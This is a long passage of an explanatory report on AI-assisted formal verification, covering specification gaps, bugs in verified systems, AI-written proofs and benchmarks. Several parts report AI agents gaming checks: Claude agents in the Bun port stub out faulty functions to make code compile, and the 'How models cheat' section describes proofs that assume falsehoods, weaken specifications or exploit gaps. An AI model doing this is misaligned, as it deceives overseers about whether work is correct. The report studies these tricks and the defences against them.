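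A theorem can also be true only because nothing satisfies its assumptions. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark by Cornish and colleagues. An AI tool had to translate the claim "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" into Lean. The claim is false because the correct value is 45. The tool declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the translated claim has no counterexample and Lean accepts a proof of it.

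### Bugs in three verified distributed systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) looked for bugs in three research systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system stores copies of data on several servers and uses a protocol meant to keep the copies consistent when messages arrive late or a server crashes. Such protocols are notoriously hard to implement.

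The researchers read the code and specifications, and ran the systems with a tool that duplicated and reordered network packets and made disk operations fail. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They also looked for bugs known from unproved systems. After more than eight months they had 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols:

| Where the bug was | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar |
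|---|---|---|---|
| Layer connecting the proved code to the network and disk | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting layer could make a server crash or hang. Verdi, for example, saved a snapshot of its data every 1,000 events but erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data. Chapar's algorithm depended on a reliable network, but its code sent updates by UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicate of an old update could therefore overwrite a newer one.

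One crash happened in code that Verdi's tools had generated from the proved part. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a recursive function ran out of stack memory. The proof didn't cover memory use, and neither does CompCert's.

IronFleet's specification didn't require the server to recognise repeated requests, although its code did. A client that gets no answer sends its request again, and a server that doesn't recognise the repeat might add the same payment to an account twice. The researchers disabled the code's detection of repeats by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers confirmed this but didn't consider it a bug. They had promised linearizability, a standard consistency property, and as they understood the term it didn't include handling each request exactly once. They added a comment to the code to make this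 clear.

The worst problem with the tools came from two mistakes. IronFleet came with a prover that couldn't start, because somebody had packaged a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries. The tool that ran the prover stopped reading after the line giving the number of errors found, so it missed the next message, that the prover had died. It therefore reported any program as verified, even one that asserted something false.

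Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports from four unproved systems, including the widely used databases Cassandra and etcd. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unproved systems have many more features and users. Still, finding no protocol bugs in the proved systems after eight months of searching is good evidence that the proofs worked. A proved part can violate its proved properties only if the code has a bug and the specification or checker has a matching mistake that hides it, whereas one mistake is enough in an unproved part.

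HACL*, a cryptographic library used in Firefox and Linux, fits this pattern. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports that the project twice found bugs in its specifications in nine years. Users more often found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unproved C that accompany about 135,000 lines generated from proved source.

### The bug underneath lean-zip

In early 2026 Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Anthropic's Claude convert zlib to Lean. Zlib is a C library for compressing data, and countless programs contain it. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, explains that Claude wrote a readable Lean version, ran zlib's existing tests on it and then proved theorems about it. It took about 660 sessions, according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026). The main theorem, in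 simplified notation, is:

```
for all data smaller than 1 gigabyte, at every compression level:
    decompress(compress(data, level)) = data
```

The theorem excludes inputs of a gigabyte or more, although de Moura, Lean's chief architect, advertised the result with the words "Proved. For every possible input." in the slides for a March talk, *Lean* (2026). He expects a human engineer could remove the limit.

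A larger gap is that this theorem would also be true of two functions that return their input unchanged. lean-zip's tests rule that out, and the agents proved further results about parts of the format. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, but an attacker would send a file that no correct compressor would produce.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how an outside researcher tried such files. The researcher gave the code to another Claude agent, after removing the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't assume the program was correct and give up. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of altered inputs and watch for crashes, and wrote 48 attack files by hand. The testing took about 19 hours and 105 million runs, and exposed two bugs.

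The more serious flaw was in Lean's runtime, the C++ support code that every Lean program uses. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime allocated 24 + n bytes, including 24 for a header. But 64-bit numbers wrap around at 2⁶⁴, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is 23. The runtime then allocated only 23 bytes but let the program read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into the array. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this if it listed its compressed data as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes long. Every version of Lean 4 had the flaw. The developers fixed it on 14 April, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026) adds that similar overflows should now stop the program instead of corrupting memory.

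The other bug was in the module that reads ZIP archives, which the agents had proved nothing about. The module tried to reserve as much memory as the size stated in the file, without checking that size, so a tiny file with a stated size of several exabytes crashed the program. The standard unzip program first compares the stated size with the actual size of the file. That check would have stopped both attack files, but other Lean programs could still have triggered the flaw in the runtime.

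The tester was still impressed, because the fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code and both bugs lay outside the proofs. However, the absence of memory errors is probably due more to the Lean language, which prevents most of them in any program, than to the theorem about restoring data. The tester concluded that verification depends on asking the right questions and choosing what to trust.

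### The dispute over "formally verified"

Lean-zip was one of several cases in 2026 that started arguments over what "formally verified" guarantees. The angriest was about cryptography. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists 13 vulnerabilities in libraries from Cryspen, a company the paper calls CE Labs. Nine were in unproved code, and one of these caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant and a false proof.

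Bhargavan, who works at Cryspen, replied in February that the company documents what it has proved, and that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, disputed this the same day in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026). They seem to disagree partly about terms, since Bhargavan's claim was about the code, and the four flaws in Kobeissi's final list are in what people had proved about it. But a customer who reads "verified" would presumably expect the specification to be right too.

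Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, a company that verifies software for clients. They were responding to an Anthropic manager who had asked Claude to formalise a program in Lean, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They agree that the bugs were real, but argue that easier proofs have moved the hard work to writing specifications and modelling the program.

When a language model reads ordinary code and describes it in a proof language, the proof applies to the description, not the code. In one benchmark, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of etcd's protocol. Claude largely reproduced the model from the paper that introduced the protocol. It passed every check but had little to do with etcd. Descriptions written by leading language models scored nearly 100% for syntax and about 46% for matching the real code. Tolmach and Klaus have a commercial reason to stress the difficulty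 of modelling, but these figures come from other people's research. Newer language models will probably score higher, but Lean's checker still won't identify which descriptions are wrong.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, goes further and argues that readers can't check the claim "formally verified" at all. Anyone can check a bug report by trying the input it supplies, but somebody who announces a proof claims something about every input, and one mistake in the definitions, the model of the program or the prover can undo it. Readers used to rely on reputation. They could assume that the teams behind CompCert and seL4 hadn't spent years proving something trivial, and other researchers had reviewed their work and built on it. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" by perhaps a thousand, far more than anyone can review that way.

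Keles, who is otherwise optimistic about formal verification, wants people to stop using the phrase and instead name the properties they proved and everything they trusted. For lean-zip, this might be "decompression restores any input under 1 gigabyte that lean-zip compressed, provided that Lean's checker, compiler and runtime are correct." This seems clearly better and takes almost no extra work, though a user who can't read the theorem would still need to trust somebody who can.

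### Smaller trusted bases and better tests

De Moura answers doubts about the prover with a small kernel, the core of the proof assistant, which checks every step of every proof in a few thousand lines of code. He also relies on independent versions of the kernel to catch its bugs. In the summer of 2026, people and AI models attacked this arrangement with some success.

On 22 July, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that let a malicious program get any false theorem accepted. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Six days later they fixed another bug, which had let through a false proof about the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. The same proof also passed the main independent checker, nanoda, because of an unrelated bug there, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug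 14576*. In August the developers fixed several more bugs, some of which OpenAI had found with its internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) reports that nanoda rejected some of the resulting false proofs but accepted one.

Attacks don't have to go through the kernel either. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a nonsensical proof as correct because of a flaw in a function that cuts up strings.

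A person making honest mistakes would be very unlikely to trigger any of these bugs, but an AI agent that searches hard for anything the checker will accept might. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones. For high-risk cases, it recommends that a person write the theorem in a separate file and use Lean's *Comparator* to recheck the proof and confirm that it proves exactly that theorem. Comparator can now run nanoda as well. Even so, the guide lists one assumption that no tool removes, which is that the person wrote down the right theorem.

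People can at least test a specification. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables random pieces of a program and checks whether the proof still succeeds. If it does, the specification probably doesn't require whatever those pieces did. When run on the relevant functions, the tool rediscovered IronFleet's missing requirement after an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts, depending on the function.

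They also derived consequences from the specification. For a simple counter running on IronFleet, they proved that a single "add one" request could leave the counter at any value, which readers can see is wrong without knowing much logic.

De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one. For example, a fast sorting routine could be required to match one that repeatedly picks the smallest remaining number, which would rule out the list of zeros. Tolmach and Klaus recommend checking an AI-written model by running it and the real program on the same random inputs and comparing the results.

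Another approach is to prove properties of the compiled program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports such proofs, written by Claude, for 123 open-source libraries. With this approach, nobody has to trust the compiler or a mathematical definition of the source language. A proof about everything in lean-zip's compiled program would also have had to cover the runtime. Keles welcomes this method but thinks it solves a small part of the problem, since people must still trust the models of the processor and of how Linux runs a program.

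### Who can review a specification

Rozier (2016) warned of "garbage in, garbage out" in formal methods long before AI models wrote proofs. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* suggests that once a good specification exists, verifying a system is "not difficult, merely expensive". AI is now making verification cheap, so more of the remaining cost is in the specification.

Reviewing a specification takes knowledge of both the subject and the logic. Tolmach and Klaus use the example of a queue that several parts of a program share. Somebody has to decide whether items must leave in the order they arrived, whether memory can run out, and which operations other parts of the program can interrupt. An engineer who knows how the queue will be used may not notice that a formula allows the wrong order, while a logician who would notice may not know that memory can run out. Fonseca and colleagues,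 who study distributed systems, say that the gap in IronFleet's specification wasn't obvious even to them at first.

Tolmach and Klaus write that seL4 needed years of expert work on its specification. According to its own records, the seL4 team spent far less time on the specifications than on the proofs. But as on SHOLIS, the people writing the proofs were also reviewing the specifications. If an AI model writes the proof, somebody has to review the specification separately.

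The extra cost need not be large. seL4's specification has about 4,900 lines. If two specialists each read 20 lines an hour, which is a guess, the review takes 490 hours, or roughly 0.3 person-years. That is about $40,000 at the seL4 team's labour costs, and even three times as much would be small compared with the old cost of the proof. But few people can do this work, and they must redo some of it whenever the requirements change.

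A proof also assumes that people agree on what the program should do. Galois lists compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels as systems where people usually agree, and these are also where formal verification has had its successes. Keles compares a database to a car's engine, whose requirements an engineer can write down, and a user interface to the car's seat, since no formula defines a comfortable seat.

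## AI models that write code together with its proof

Once somebody has written a specification, an AI model can often produce both the program and its proof. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, collected thousands of tasks of this kind. One is to add two binary numbers, each stored as a list of digits that starts with the ones digit. In simplified notation, the specification is:

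```
add(a, b) returns c
  requires  a and b contain only 0s and 1s
  ensures   c contains only 0s and 1s
  ensures   value(c) = value(a) + value(b)
```

The model works in a loop:

1. It receives the specification and writes a program, together with a proof that the program meets it.
2. A script searches the answer for known ways of cheating, and the checker tries to verify it.
3. If the answer passes both tests, the loop ends. Otherwise the model receives the error messages and tries again. Most tasks in this benchmark allowed five attempts.

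The checker makes the model's reliability matter less. If only one attempt in five is correct, a user without a checker gets a wrong program 80% of the time and may not notice. With a checker and independent attempts, the chance of getting at least one correct program is 67% in five attempts and 99% in 20. Real attempts aren't independent, because error messages improve later ones and a model can keep repeating the same mistake.

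The specification matters more, because the loop stops at the first program the checker accepts. If somebody forgets the first "ensures" line, a program that never carries would pass. It would add 1 and 1 to get the single digit 2, and the value of that list is 2.

A gap like this does more damage on harder tasks. If 1% of attempts exploit it and another 20% are correct, about one in 21 accepted programs is wrong. If 1% still exploit it but only 0.1% are correct, ten in 11 accepted programs are wrong, and allowing more attempts doesn't lower that share.

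The blog post *Kirk, Scotty, and Spock* recommends a double loop. A person comments on the specification until it matches what they want, and a prover rejects the program until it matches the specification.

### Code that only has to pass a type checker

The lightest form of the loop uses a type checker, which needs no separate specification or proof.

A language model writes code in short pieces called tokens. Type-constrained generation, a technique from 2025, blocks any token that would make it impossible to finish a program the type checker accepts. For example, a model writing TypeScript might have produced `let n: number = name.`, where `n` must be a number and `name` is text. It can continue with `length`, which is a number, or with `toUpperCase()`, which returns text but can be followed by `.length`. It can't end the line until the expression gives a number. A program written this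 way will pass the type checker, but it may still be wrong, such as by counting the letters in a name instead of the words.

A model can also write freely and correct the type errors afterwards. The largest example is the port of Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, from Zig to Rust. Zig programmers manage memory by hand, and Bun kept suffering from crashes and memory leaks, many of them caused by mistakes that safe Rust would reject. In Sumner (2026), *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator estimates that a small team would have needed a year to translate its 535,496 lines. Claude did it in 11 days in May 2026, under Sumner's supervision. (Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns Bun and employs Sumner.)

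After a first translation of 1,448 files, the Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors. Sumner divided them among 64 copies of Claude, some of which wrote fixes while others reviewed them. The agents had been told to make everything compile, and at first they did so by replacing faulty functions with empty stubs. Sumner then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

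The compiler couldn't check whether the new Bun behaved like the old one, so Sumner relied on Bun's existing test suite. The suite contains about a million assertions, and it worked for both versions because it is written in TypeScript.

The port also used many of Rust's unsafe blocks. In *AI and Rust triggers*, a FreeBSD forum discussion, one user counted 10,428 lines that open such a block, or roughly one for every 70 lines of Rust. Vanek reports a count of 13,000 in *Bun's million-line Rust rewrite is now mainline*. If the average block were three lines long, the lower count would put about 4% of the code in unsafe blocks, the same share as in Android's Rust. But the blocks are spread across 736 files, about half of all files, so reviewers can't concentrate on a few risky places.

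Sumner chose to imitate the Zig code closely and remove unsafe blocks later, which made the translation easier to compare with the original. Until those blocks are removed, some of the old kinds of mistake can still get through. In one case, the Rust compiler accepted code that called a C library to close a connection later but freed the connection's memory immediately. The library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again, but the reviewing agents caught the mistake.

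The port is already in wide use. Willison quotes Sumner as saying that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on it since June.

### From small exercises to whole programs

Full proofs are harder, but models have improved quickly. In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues reported that off-the-shelf models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Verus adds specifications and automatic proof to Rust. Most tasks asked for a single function. Adding a description in ordinary language made no significant difference.

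By May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had solved 95.0% of 423 Lean tasks from the benchmark. Yao (2026) reached this result in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* by letting the model search Lean's mathematics library and calling the model up to 50 times per task. With the original procedure and no extended reasoning, newer American models did about as well as older ones, so much of the improvement probably came from the additional calls and the search tool. When Yao divided the work among several agents, they solved more of the moderately difficult tasks with less computing, but a single agent working without interruption did better on the hardest ones.

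Short exercises are weak evidence about real software. *VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) took 849 proof tasks from eight Rust systems, including an operating system and a storage system. The tasks averaged 947 lines, more than half of them specification, while those in an earlier benchmark averaged 32. The models had to write proofs for existing code. The best combination of model and agent completed over 80% of the tasks, in about seven minutes each. An earlier project using GPT-4o had completed at most 20% on three similar systems.

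Agents have since written larger programs. Fang and Xiong (2026), in *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 for an interpreter that imitates a simple RISC-V processor. In 30 minutes, without human help, it wrote 1,859 lines of proved Rocq code covering 47 instructions. Another tool then translated the code into C++.

The agent also decided what to prove. For an instruction that jumps to a computed address and saves the address to return to, it chose four properties:

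- The chosen register receives the return address.
- The processor continues at the target address.
- The target address is even.
- Memory and all other registers stay the same.

The last property is easy to forget, but without it an instruction could jump correctly and still corrupt an unrelated register. The second property defines the target address with `jalr_target`, a function the program also uses. If that function were wrong, the program and the specification could be wrong in the same way, and the proof would still succeed. The interpreter passed 265 tests and ran through 12 hours of fuzzing without crashing, though a language model also wrote the tests. Fang and Xiong assume that the tool that produces the C++ is correct, and the surrounding C++ that handles input and output has no proof.

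In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) keep a person in charge of the specification. They used Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 to verify 37 complex algorithms, many within hours to a few days. One was the Hopcroft–Tarjan test, which determines whether a network stays connected after losing any two of its points. The agent first turns a published description of the algorithm into pseudocode and a contract. A person then reviews both, after which the agent can't change the contract without permission.

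Before trying to prove a loop invariant, the agent tests it on random inputs. This saves time because an invariant can be true in every run and still be useless for a proof. For example, if a loop starts with x at 0 and adds 2 on every pass, "x is not 5" is always true. But knowing only that x is not 5 before a pass doesn't rule out 5 after it, because x could be 3. The agent can discover this by changing a real value of x from 4 to 3 and running the loop once. The stronger invariant "x is even" works. In a further test, the agent drops parts of the invariant one at a time to see whether the proof needs them.

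### Why results differ between languages

Dafny's lead in 2025 makes sense because its automatic prover fills in most of the proof steps, whereas a Lean proof usually has to spell out more of them. But the comparison was unfair to Lean, because about 63% of the usable Lean tasks came from a collection with no Dafny or Verus version, and some of those required several functions to work together.

The amount of training data seems to matter less. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of about 779 Dafny projects on GitHub, against over 5 million for popular languages such as Java and Python. A talk on Lean's website counts more than 9,000 projects that depend on Lean. If training data decided the outcome, Lean should have beaten Dafny. Models also do well on code they can't have memorised. Yang and colleagues report 83% success on an operating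 system its developers hadn't yet published, and that the models proved 33 further statements the developers hadn't finished.

Scarce data does cause some mistakes. In *TrustedCode* (Danial and Khan, 2026), an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, translated ten Python programs for a proof tool called Why3. About half of the errors came from unfamiliarity with Why3's libraries, and the model sometimes used modules that didn't exist. An agent that can search the library, like Yao's, should make fewer such mistakes.

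Feedback from a verifier can make up for much of a model's limited training in a language. Erfan and colleagues gave seven freely downloadable models 11 programming-contest problems to solve in Dafny. With only the problem descriptions, almost every attempt failed. When the researchers supplied the function's inputs and outputs and sent back the verifier's errors, Gemma 4 31B solved ten of the 11 and GPT-OSS 120B solved nine.

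The kind of feedback matters too. Fang and Xiong also ran their agent with Dafny instead of Rocq, and it failed to finish within 30 minutes. When a Rocq proof gets stuck, Rocq shows what has been proved so far and what remains. Dafny's prover often just timed out. One run with each tool is weak evidence, and Wesselink and colleagues proved much harder algorithms in Dafny. However, they had to build a tool to find the steps that take the prover the most effort.

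Strict rules can help a machine even if they annoy people. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* (2025) describes Lean's rules as exhausting for people but useful to an agent, because they produce detailed errors it can work from. The agent became noticeably better at proofs once it could also look up the state of an unfinished proof.

### How much human time AI saves

The best-documented comparison concerns Move's borrow checker, which rejects smart contracts that might use a reference to data that no longer exists. *Tracking Borrows with Regular Expressions* (Nowacki, Blackshear and colleagues, 2026) presents a new version of the checker and proves that its rules are sound. Co-author Ilya Sergey directed Claude while it wrote about 39,000 lines of Lean in 27 working days. The estimate for the same work without AI is five to six months in a talk on Lean's website and a person-year in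 the paper. By these estimates, AI made the work four to nine times as fast.

Claude handled routine cases well and was especially good at repairing proofs after a change. Adding lists to the language affected more than 30 files but took only a day. Claude was worse at finding new ideas. To show that writing through one reference leaves the other references valid, it tried to prove that all references are connected, which is false. Sergey had to supply a different argument, based on the old and new values having the same type.

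Writing a proof can reveal faults, as it did on SHOLIS, and this is also true when a machine writes the proof. Failed proofs of the borrow checker exposed two errors in the Lean statement of its rules and a design error that made the checker reject safe programs.

*lf-lean* (Gross, Saraswat and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger saving. AI agents translated 1,276 statements from a textbook on logic and programming from Rocq to Lean, and proved that each translation had the same meaning as the original. They completed 1,237 (97%) without help. A person spent about 15 hours solving six very hard statements that were blocking the rest, and the agents then finished the other 33.

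The agents translated one statement at a time and could rely on those already proved. When an agent instead had to translate a statement together with all its dependencies, it never succeeded if there were more than nine.

Gross and colleagues estimate that people would have needed 2.75 years, 2.5 of them for the proofs, and calculate that AI made the proof work over 350 times as fast. That figure is much too high. They appear to have estimated the human time by applying the median pace of past projects such as seL4 and CompCert, 2,558 lines of verified code per person-year, to the textbook's 6,000 lines of statements. Proving facts about textbook examples is probably easier than proving an operating-system kernel correct. The 15 hours also exclude the time spent building the software that set the tasks and graded the answers.

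Nobody did either project a second time without AI, so all of these human baselines are estimates, which can be badly wrong. Galois mentions an experiment by the research group METR in which programmers believed that AI had made them faster when it had actually slowed them down. The Galois project, done in 2025 with weaker models, probably took longer than it would have by hand, because the agent occasionally misunderstood a concept and then built on the mistake.

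### How models cheat

A model that can't prove a theorem may look for another way to satisfy the checker. The agents that wrote SPARK code and translated CompCert both did this, and the benchmarks have revealed further methods:

| What the model does | Why the checker accepts it | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the prover to assume something false | Any statement follows from a false one | A search for forbidden statements |
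| Adds a helpful lemma without proving it | The lemma counts as an assumption | A list of everything the proof assumes |
| Weakens the specification, or a definition it uses | The new theorem is easier, but true | A lock on both |
| Allows fewer inputs | The program no longer has to handle the difficult ones | Comparison with a person's specification |
| Exploits a gap in the specification | The program really does meet it | Tests that the model hasn't seen |

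Searching for forbidden statements takes little compute, and Yang and colleagues gave their agents a tool that does it. They listed the banned tricks in the agents' instructions and told the agents to run the tool before finishing.

If only the text of a specification is locked, an agent could still change its meaning, for example by redefining "sorted" to be true of every list. Wesselink and colleagues therefore also lock every definition that the specification depends on.

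This doesn't work if the model has to write the specification itself. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 400 tasks of this kind in C, Java, Rust and Python, and finds that the specifications are a major bottleneck. A model's specification is acceptable only if it guarantees at least as much about the result as requirements written by people, and restricts the input no more than they do. For example, the specification for a function that averages a list may require the list to be non-empty, but not to contain exactly one number.

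How often wrong answers pass depends on how much the specification requires. eBPF's verifier, which has no specification of a program's purpose, accepted many wrong repairs. Full specifications catch more wrong answers but still have gaps. On the blog Proofs and Intuitions, Yueyang Feng and Ilya Sergey report testing AI-written specifications on automatically generated inputs and finding that 10% of the specifications in leading benchmarks required too little.

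Sometimes the fault lies in the task. Bursuc and colleagues found a handful of tasks with trivial solutions, some because an AI translation had lost part of the specification and others because the original, written by people, was incomplete. They also hid some tests from the models, which could otherwise have written programs just to pass them.

In Lean, any two true statements are logically equivalent, so an agent could translate the theorem "my compiler is correct" as "true" and prove the two equivalent. Gross and colleagues closed this loophole by also requiring the parts of each statement to correspond. Their grader also stops an agent from defining the real numbers as an empty set while assuming the usual facts about them. Those assumptions would contradict the definition, which would let the agent prove anything.

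The main theorem about Move's borrow checker has 23 assumptions, and Claude wrote most of the theorem's statement. To make sure that real programs can satisfy all 23, Nowacki and colleagues built a test of whether a given program meets them, and 31 test programs passed. They also ran the Lean version of the checker on 156 programs from the Move compiler's tests, and it accepted and rejected the same programs as the real checker.

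## AI-written proofs about ordinary compiled programs

People or AI agents wrote most of the programs described so far with a proof in mind, in a restricted language or inside a proof assistant. But programmers wrote most existing software in C, C++ or Python without meaning to prove anything about it. In the autumn of 2026, three groups used AI models to prove properties of such software without rewriting it. They worked on the compiled program, the file of machine instructions that a processor runs.

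### A theorem about machine instructions

The method needs a mathematical model of the processor, which defines what each instruction does to registers and memory. It also needs a model of the operating system, which defines what may happen when the program asks for memory or reads input. The following loop adds up the bytes in a buffer, in the instruction set of RISC-V, an open processor design:

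```
loop:  beq   a0, a1, done    # stop if a0 has reached the end
       lbu   a2, 0(a0)       # read the byte at address a0
       add   a3, a3, a2      # add it to the total
       addi  a0, a0, 1       # move to the next byte
       j     loop
done:
```

In the model, the second instruction crashes the program unless the program is allowed to read address a0. Nothing in the code marks a0 as a pointer or a1 as the end of the buffer, so the prover has to find the invariant that, at the start of every pass, a0 lies between the buffer's first address and a1. If a0 equals a1, the loop ends. Otherwise a0 is below a1, so the read is safe, and adding 1 can't take a0 past a1. The gap between them shrinks by one on each pass, so the loop finishes.

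A proof about compiled code can cover a program written in any language, and nobody has to trust the compiler. But the prover has to work without the variable names, types and structure that make source code easier to reason about.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Somebody still has to say what the program should do. Anthropic and its partner Theorem took their specifications from tests that already existed. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs fuzzers on open-source libraries, and each library supplies at least one entry point, a short function that receives arbitrary bytes and passes them to the library. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how such a function becomes a theorem:

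1. A compiler combines the library and the entry point into one RISC-V program. If the source is C or C++, it also inserts checks that stop the program when it misuses memory or does something the language leaves undefined. Silent corruption then becomes a visible crash.
2. A tool combines this program with Theorem's models of RISC-V and Linux to produce the statement to prove. Nobody writes any of it by hand.
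3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.

In simplified notation, the statement is:

```
for every input smaller than 64 MB,
every memory layout and every response from Linux in the model:
    the program finishes normally,
    with no memory error and no failed assertion
```

The theorem covers every input below 64 MB. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, and a fuzzer might try billions of them.

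When a proof attempt exposed a bug, the agent patched the library, the tool generated a new statement for the patched program, and the agent proved that instead. An agent could cheat by patching a program until it did nothing that might crash, so the researchers penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and audited every patch.

The agents completed proofs for 239 entry points in 123 libraries and found hundreds of bugs, some of which had gone undetected for years. Fuzzing was unlikely to find some of the bugs because only inputs of tens of megabytes triggered them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the example of a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Where an agent had to patch a library, the theorem applies to the patched version,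 so users get the guarantee only if they install the patch.

The proofs total about 180 million lines. According to OpenNET, a program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. A proof of that length would have 150 lines for each of the roughly 4,000 lines of C in cJSON, a library that reads JSON data, even though the fuzz test exercises only part of the library. By comparison, seL4's proof has only 23 lines per line of C.

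The ratio is so high partly because one line of C usually becomes several instructions. The compiled program also contains its own copy of the C standard library, the code that runs before the main function, and all the inserted checks. Human provers also have a strong reason to look for short, reusable arguments, because they have to write the proof and repair it later. An agent has much less reason to do so, and nobody needs to read its proofs.

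OpenNET reports two further results with fuller specifications. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for that format. It also wrote a new interpreter in Rust for a subset of Python, and used Verus to prove that the interpreter matches a formal description of Python's behaviour. The interpreter agreed with CPython, the standard interpreter, on 99.95% of 1.7 million randomly generated programs, and the disagreements were known edge cases.

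The models leave out multithreaded programs, libraries loaded at program startup, and hardware faults, which are large gaps. Most people run the 123 libraries on x86 or Arm processors and load them dynamically, so the theorems don't cover the exact programs on their computers. Lim and colleagues also say that the token cost of generating proofs must fall before verification can become as routine as fuzzing.

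### One test is not the whole library

Lim and colleagues have worked on fuzzing for a decade, and they think fuzz tests make poor specifications. Their example is a small library with three functions that open a data stream, read from it and close it. The read function should return no more than the data left in the stream, but it mistakenly compares the request with the stream's total length.

Suppose the stream has 64 bytes and a program asks for 40 bytes twice. The first read is fine. The second starts at byte 40, and the library allows it because 40 is less than 64, so it reads 16 bytes past the end. The library's fuzz test opens a stream, reads once and closes it. An agent can correctly prove that this test never crashes on any input, but the bug remains for any program that reads twice.

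For 29 of the 32 libraries whose proofs are public, the researchers calculated the share of each library's public functions that appear in its fuzz test. The average was 22%, with 6.5% for cJSON and 58% for the compression library zlib. These figures understate how much code the proofs cover, since a public function can call many others internally. But even a test that includes every public function may call them in only one order.

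Lim and colleagues propose "verification harnesses" instead. A harness treats its input bytes as a list of instructions, such as "open, read 40, read 40, close", and skips any step that breaks the library's rules, such as reading from a closed stream. A proof about a harness would cover every legal way of using the functions it includes. AI agents wrote harnesses for all 29 libraries, covering 89% of the public functions on average, and the researchers needed to review them only lightly. Ordinary fuzzing with these harnesses has already found new bugs.

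Nobody has yet proved a theorem that covers any number of calls. The prover can't follow a fixed sequence, so it needs an invariant that holds after every call. In the stream example, the invariant is that the current position never exceeds the total length. For a real library, it might have to describe linked objects in memory in terms of machine addresses. Lim and colleagues suspect that agents will have to recover the structure of the source code to write such an invariant.

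If the theorem is only about crashes, even a perfect harness would miss many bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work, rarely cause failures that automated tests detect. For example, a library that adds a payment to the wrong account doesn't crash. Some fuzz tests check more than crashes, such as whether decompressing a compressed file restores the original. The theorem then includes that check.

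### Signal's encryption

Google DeepMind proved much stronger properties of a single program, libsignal. It is the reference implementation of Signal's protocol, which encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) presents proofs about libsignal's machine code for 64-bit Arm processors.

In their system, one agent writes the specification in Lean under human guidance, and other agents then search for proofs by themselves. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel verifies it against the approved specification, so the proving agents can't make their task easier by weakening the theorem.

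The proofs cover two parts of the protocol. The first is the handshake, in which two devices agree on a secret key by a method designed to resist quantum computers. The second is the Triple Ratchet, which keeps replacing the keys during the conversation. The agents proved four main properties:

- **Handshake secrecy:** an eavesdropper can't learn the first key.
- **Authentication:** an attacker can't pose as one of the two people.
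- **Forward secrecy:** somebody who steals the current keys can't use them to read earlier messages.
- **Post-compromise security:** after such a theft, the conversation can become secret again.

Researchers usually prove such properties about a protocol's design, but an implementation can still violate them, for example by reusing a key that it should have deleted. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe their proofs as the first to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

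Some of the proofs are symbolic, which means they assume perfect cryptography, where an attacker without the key learns nothing from an encrypted message. If someone broke the underlying cipher, these theorems would still be true, but the messages would no longer be secret. Other proofs are computational. They treat encryption as an algorithm that an attacker with limited computing power has only a tiny chance of breaking, provided that certain mathematical problems are hard.

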